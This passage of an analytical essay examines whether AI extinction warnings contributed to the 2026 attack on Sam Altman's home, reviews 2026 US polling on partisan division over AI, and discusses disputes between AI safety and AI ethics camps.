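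She offers several parallels. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, mailed bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology was ruining humanity. The Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, split from the Rationalists, an online community where many people worry about AI. ISIS used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality. White supremacists who call themselves accelerationists attack power stations and other targets to hasten society's collapse. They are unrelated to the accelerationists who want AI built faster.

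These cases show that apocalyptic belief and violence can go together, but Abrams chose them because they were violent. The violence also had other causes. Kaczynski complained largely about freedom that people had already lost, and ISIS had an army and a territory to defend. Abrams reports that the Zizians' leader came to favor violence to stop AI, but the dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and none of them ran an AI company. A fair comparison would include apocalyptic believers who harmed nobody, such as the Millerites, who handed out pamphlets when they expected the world to end within months.

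As evidence of a general link between belief and violence, Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. The poll measured how common the belief is, not whether believers are more violent. Forty percent of American adults is roughly 100 million people, so the belief is nowhere near enough to make someone attack a stranger.

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger examined groups such as the Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo, and concluded that expecting a catastrophe does not by itself make a group violent. Much depended on whether the group felt persecuted, was failing to reach its goals, or thought it had to overthrow the existing order itself. Most of her cases ended in deaths, so they can't show how often apocalyptic groups turn violent. The groups were also communities with leaders,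 whereas Moreno-Gama was a community college student who posted on other people's forums.

### What one case can show

If prosecutors are right about the April attack, at least one person was willing to commit violence over the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The attack can't show how much extinction warnings raise the risk of violence, or whether Moreno-Gama would have attacked someone else if he had never heard one.

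Warnings about AI could cause some attacks even though, as defenders of the warnings can point out, such attacks are extremely rare among the people who hear them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people believe AI will probably kill everyone, and that this belief triples a person's chance of attempting an attack in a given year, from 1 in 100 million to 3 in 100 million. The belief would cause about one extra attack a year. Yet a survey of a million believers would probably include no attackers, and anyone who treated a particular believer as dangerous would almost always be wrong.

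Comparing periods with many warnings to periods with few would be more informative. Extinction warnings have been prominent since the spring of 2023. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026, described a recent surge in threats against AI companies but only one serious attempt at harm. Three years of warnings had therefore passed before the first attack of this kind, which suggests that any effect is small or slow. The *Journal* connected the threats with growing opposition to AI in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Americans' pessimism about AI comes mostly from nearer concerns, such as automation at work and damage to relationships. If anger about jobs and anger about extinction rose together, it would be hard to say which produced the threats.

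At least one of the threats had a motive that did not depend on warnings that AI might end the world. In April, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children as "punishment" for something he said the company had stolen.

Moreno-Gama also had a model for violence against executives that did not come from apocalyptic rhetoric. He discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. That killing made news because of anger at insurance companies, and it gave anyone with a grievance against a company an example to copy.

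Mental illness, the other reported cause, can work together with the warnings, though people often treat the two as alternatives. An illness may make someone ready to commit violence, while the ideas around him influence whom he attacks. In that case, Moreno-Gama might have been dangerous to somebody else without the extinction warnings. Softer warnings would then have protected Altman but not necessarily prevented an attack on another person, while treatment might have prevented any attack. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and that his problems had begun recently. He had joined an online forum about pausing AI about two years earlier, so his interest in the danger may well have come before the illness, though neither date is exact.

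### Someone to punish

Abrams explains why a believer might abandon ordinary restraints. Burke's idea of victimage, in which people relieve guilt by putting it on a victim, explains why the violence would fall on a particular person. That idea led to the prediction that tragic warnings start a search for someone to punish. No rhetorical scholar appears to have analyzed Moreno-Gama's document, so this reading is new, and it rests on the few lines the FBI quoted.

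Parts of the document fit Burke's account very closely. It named executives and investors as culprits, and its letter told Altman to take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". The letter invites Altman to admit his guilt after an attack meant to make him the scapegoat. The vocabulary is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, however, because anyone who grew up around a church would know the word "redeem". Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to neighbors, the owners of the house where the accused man lived were involved with their church.

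His sense of time fits the prediction less well. "Close to midnight" means midnight hasn't come, and "time to actually act" implies acting could still help. If the end were fixed, an attack could achieve only revenge, so his story is closer to melodrama than to the tragic frame.

This complicates the usual advice to present the future as still open. People who think there is still time have a reason to act, and though nearly all of them will sign a petition or do nothing, their belief doesn't rule out violence. The other half of the comic frame, which treats developers as mistaken rather than wicked, seems more likely to discourage an attacker, but one case can't confirm this. Waiting for an attack would be neither ethical nor practical, but the four-version experiment on frames could test the idea indirectly by asking readers of each version whether they want executives to suffer.

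The document's author also gave a reason that has little to do with punishment, writing that he "must lead by example" to show that he was sincere. An attacker gives up his freedom, as Coxon gave up his shares, but he also tries to kill someone.

When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, his audience already knows who is building it, whereas a preacher who foretells the Antichrist leaves his listeners to work out who it is. Abrams's decision to address executives is therefore sensible, even if her causal claim is unproven. But the executives could also reduce the provocation by changing what they build, not only how they talk about it.

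The April attack is one example that partly fits the prediction about punishment, but it doesn't show that warnings make audiences in general more punitive. The large campaigns against AI mostly demand laws, a pause or a treaty. A better test would ask people before and after a warning whether they wanted to prosecute AI executives, but none of the published experiments did this.

### The warners' answer

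Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the attack drew attention to two similarly named groups in the movement, both of which said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. A few online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its Discord server, an online chat forum open to anyone, about two years earlier. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he had posted 34 messages there and had no other involvement. The web address of Fortune's profile of him included the phrase "a 20 year old ai doomer", though "ai doomer" is a label that also covers thousands of peaceful people.

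The prosecutors who announced the charges did not blame the movement. If Wessinger is right that feeling persecuted can push a group toward violence, treating ordinary campaigners as accomplices might make another attack more likely.

Safety groups condemned the attack without qualification. PauseAI wrote that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). These groups' warnings could still contribute to violence, even though they oppose it.

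PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path to act on concerns about AI". On this view, campaigns make violence less likely because frightened people are more dangerous when they have no way to act on their fear. The research on efficacy makes this plausible, but Moreno-Gama's own history counts against it, since he had found such groups and, according to his lawyer, had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

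Stop AI says that Moreno-Gama asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting when someone told him yes. The rule against talk of violence kept it off the forum, but may also have meant that nobody there had a chance to argue with him.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, removing the head of one company would save nobody, and an attack discredits the people trying to negotiate a treaty. This is a good argument against such attacks, and it should appeal even to someone who thinks the end of the world would excuse a murder, though it is unlikely to persuade someone in acute psychosis.

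Warners can also argue that the chance someone may misuse a true warning doesn't justify withholding it. If a doctor had told the people of Libby, Montana, that asbestos was killing them, and one of them had then attacked a manager, the doctor would still have been right to warn the town, because silence would have left everyone else breathing the dust. Silence about extinction would do far more harm if the warnings are true, and if they are false, that is reason enough to stop making them. The risk of violence therefore does little to settle whether to warn people. eWeek reported that Altman himself rejected the violence but accepted that the fear of AI was justified.

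The argument justifies the content of a warning, but not every way of wording it. The doctor could have described the danger without calling the manager a murderer, and a warner can usually describe a machine's dangers without suggesting that its makers deserve to die. Accelerationists should show the same restraint. Someone who took Andreessen's talk of murder or Thiel's talk of the Antichrist literally would also know whom to blame. Abrams includes Thiel's lectures among the apocalyptic talk that worries her.

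## American opinion in 2026: has the debate polarized?

A tragic warning is supposed to divide its audience into believers and unbelievers. Whether Americans have divided over AI depends on how polarization is defined. Opinions can move apart, the two sides can come to despise each other, or party leaders can take opposite positions, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, neighbors may disagree more every year about a new highway but stay friends, while both candidates for mayor support it.

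### Fear of extinction and support for slowing down

Americans are mostly uneasy about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of people recruited at random rather than volunteers. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally.

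Poll results on extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how worried they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned.

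The 27-point difference does not show that fear rose by that much, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end". In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about the chance that any technology would end the human race, and only 41 percent were concerned. Anyone who expects AI to end humanity also expects a technology to do it, so that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 percent probably don't measure the same fear. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad, or hardly concerned because it is so unlikely.

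More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's survey organization. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Quinnipiac offered four choices for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want therefore has substantial support, but well short of a majority.

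People can also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster would count him as worried without learning which concern was greatest. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI acting on its own.

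### Democrats and Republicans trade places

Measuring whether opinions have moved apart requires results by party for the same question at different times. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) gives Pew's earlier results by party, and Roser gives the latest. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares people by ideology. Single polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and YouGov (2026), and a later one in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), show how the gap varies with the question.

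| View of AI | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Tech Brew) | 2021 and 2023 | About 15 points lower | About 15 points higher |
| More concerned than excited (Tech Brew) | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited (Roser) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
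| Negative overall (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% |
| Advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| Developing too quickly (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

On Pew's general question, the parties changed places and ended up closer together than in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though Roser points out that Pew's wording was slightly different that year. The gap widened again between 2025 and 2026, but by only six points, not much more than chance could produce in polls of this size.

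The results on extinction fit the prediction of division better. Liberals and conservatives were three points apart in 2023 and 17 points apart in 2026. But the share of liberals who were worried rose by 19 points, while the share of conservatives who were worried fell by only one. If warnings had driven conservatives into disbelief, that share should have fallen further.

Opinion about the pace of AI may have split along party lines during the summer of 2026. The parties were five points apart in YouGov's poll in early June and 22 points apart in AP-NORC's in late September. The comparison is rough because pollsters word their questions and count party supporters differently. But a difference in wording would normally push both parties in the same direction, and the Democratic figure was five points higher in September than in June while the Republican figure was 12 points lower. The national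 total doesn't show this split. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September.

There is little sign that Americans have moved from the middle to the extremes, a kind of division that need not follow party lines. The share who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited was 38 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026. Almost half of the people Quinnipiac asked about human survival said they were "somewhat" or "not so" concerned, the two milder answers.

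Age divided Americans more than party did in Annenberg's poll early in the year. Fifty-three percent of adults under 30 had a negative view of AI, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and over, a gap three times as large as the one between the parties. People who never used AI were 12 points more likely than heavy users to have a negative view.

### Politicians and donors

Party leaders have grown more divided over whether to slow AI down. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). These two politicians may not represent their parties, however, and Congress was much less divided the year before. In July 2025 the Senate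 voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The money in the 2026 midterm elections did not follow party lines either. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It favored a single national framework over separate state laws. On the other side, Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen, one from each party, called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million.

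Both networks planned to support Democrats and Republicans. The rivalry set an OpenAI executive against Anthropic, so it divided the industry more clearly than the parties. The sums are what donors promised or gave in advance. They don't show how much the committees spent on particular races or whether the spending changed any votes.

Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. If AI had become as partisan as abortion or guns, most Americans would presumably have trusted one party more than the other.

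### Jobs, data centers and the party in power

The timing of the changes suggests that ordinary partisanship explains much of the gap. Republicans were more worried about AI in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats were more worried in 2026, when Trump was. People generally trust the government less when the other party runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the same reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. The extinction warnings can't easily explain a reversal, since the best-known ones came out in 2023 and reached members of both parties.

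Views of AI companies also changed. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, says that Democrats and Republicans had similarly favorable views of these companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. The newspaper links the change to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. The poll's own figures are less dramatic. Thirty-five percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

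The parties also differ on fears that have little to do with extinction warnings about AI. When YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll with a 14-point gap on jobs, nearly as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction. If the extinction warnings alone had divided people, the gap on jobs should have been much smaller.

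Americans also broadly agree about AI's effect on jobs. CBS News (2026) reported in May that most Americans, younger and older, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but competition with other countries mattered more to Republicans and environmental harm mattered more to Democrats.

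Data centers raise several of these concerns at once. Voters can oppose one because of its electricity use, its water use or its owner without having an opinion about superintelligence or ever having read an extinction warning. Data centers were prominent in major midterm races, and after the Democrats won in November, investors worried that the result would slow construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

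So the warnings may have contributed to the rise in liberal concern, but the polls are not strong evidence that they divided the parties. A change of party in the White House will be a better test. If Democratic concern then falls and Republican concern rises, partisanship was the main cause of the division. If the gap on extinction stays the same, the warnings or the events of 2026 probably had a more lasting effect.

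### Warners and critics of present harms

Hostility is easier to find among people who work on AI than among voters. People who warn of AI catastrophe have long quarreled with researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as biased hiring software and the mistreatment of workers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace how the quarrel became public in March 2023, when people who also wanted to restrain AI companies sharply criticized the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They said it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

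Bristow and colleagues call the stereotypes of the two camps "Ethics" and "Alignment" and list what each holds against the other. Critics in the Ethics camp say the Alignment camp is a closed circle of highly educated white men who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Some trace the Alignment camp's ideas to eugenics. The Alignment camp complains that its critics use insults instead of arguments, such as calling its fears a "fetish" and language models "spicy autocorrect". It also says that working only on present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

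The tragic frame probably made this quarrel worse, because a person who believes everyone is about to die will struggle to treat another problem as equally urgent. But it can't be the only cause, since the tension is several years older than the 2023 letter. The camps also compete for grants, recruits and the attention of officials, and some researchers who raised concerns about bias suffered professionally for it. Those researchers would have had reason to resent the people warning of catastrophe even if the warnings had been gentler.

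Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is mostly wrong. People in both distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies. Members of each camp also disagree among themselves on questions such as whether open models are dangerous and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology. Bristow and colleagues worry about ideological sorting, in which opinions that have no necessary connection become linked, so that knowing one of a person's views is enough to guess the rest. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea is persuasive because their own side usually opposes it. General Shanahan was one when he endorsed a book whose forecast he doubted.

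This account rests on published arguments and quotations, so it can't show how many researchers fit the stereotypes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) more systematically studied a different dispute, between optimists and pessimists about AI. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The models also sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where they diverged.

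On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI's effect on human relationships. Koçak and colleagues separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root ones were resolved. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy doesn't think people could recover from a failure.

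If this is right, the comic frame suits the quarrel between optimists and warners unusually well, because two people who want the same thing but disagree about what a machine will do can each think the other mistaken without thinking them wicked. But the finding calls for caution. Three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Guests may also be more reasonable on a long, friendly podcast than they are on social media.

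The finding doesn't easily apply to critics who focus on present harms. Bristow and colleagues also consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI a root disagreement, but they find a difference in values as well. Those who warn of catastrophe mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while these critics give priority to people who are already worst off. Evidence about superintelligence could therefore narrow the disagreement about likelihood without changing the one about values.

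Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts may turn into conflicts of identity. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives could be an early stage of this. A more worrying sign would be people choosing their forecasts based on who else believes them.

### A common opponent

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence warning of 2023, issued a statement declaring that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers came from several hostile camps, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included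 Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long argued that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement is a good counter-example to the idea that the debate has settled into fixed camps, but weaker evidence that the camps have become friendlier. In a 1939 essay on *Mein Kampf*, Burke observed that people who can unite on nothing else can unite against a shared enemy, and the statement may be a mild case of this. People can accuse a company of hypocrisy without agreeing about the danger. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic should stop racing, and an accelerationist because they think it should stop frightening people. Both can truthfully say that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings, though they would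 want opposite things from it.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the signers about their reasons, so it remains a guess that a common enemy united them. The 2023 statement blamed no one, and even the heads of AI companies signed it, so a common enemy isn't always necessary. Someone could test the guess by asking the same people to sign a sentence about what Anthropic should do next, which many would refuse to do if only their opponent united them.

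The public also has an opponent in the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust. But respondents largely agreed on a remedy, with 86 percent in favor of making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent against. Some of that agreement might disappear once actual standards are written, because respondents could imagine whatever standards they liked.
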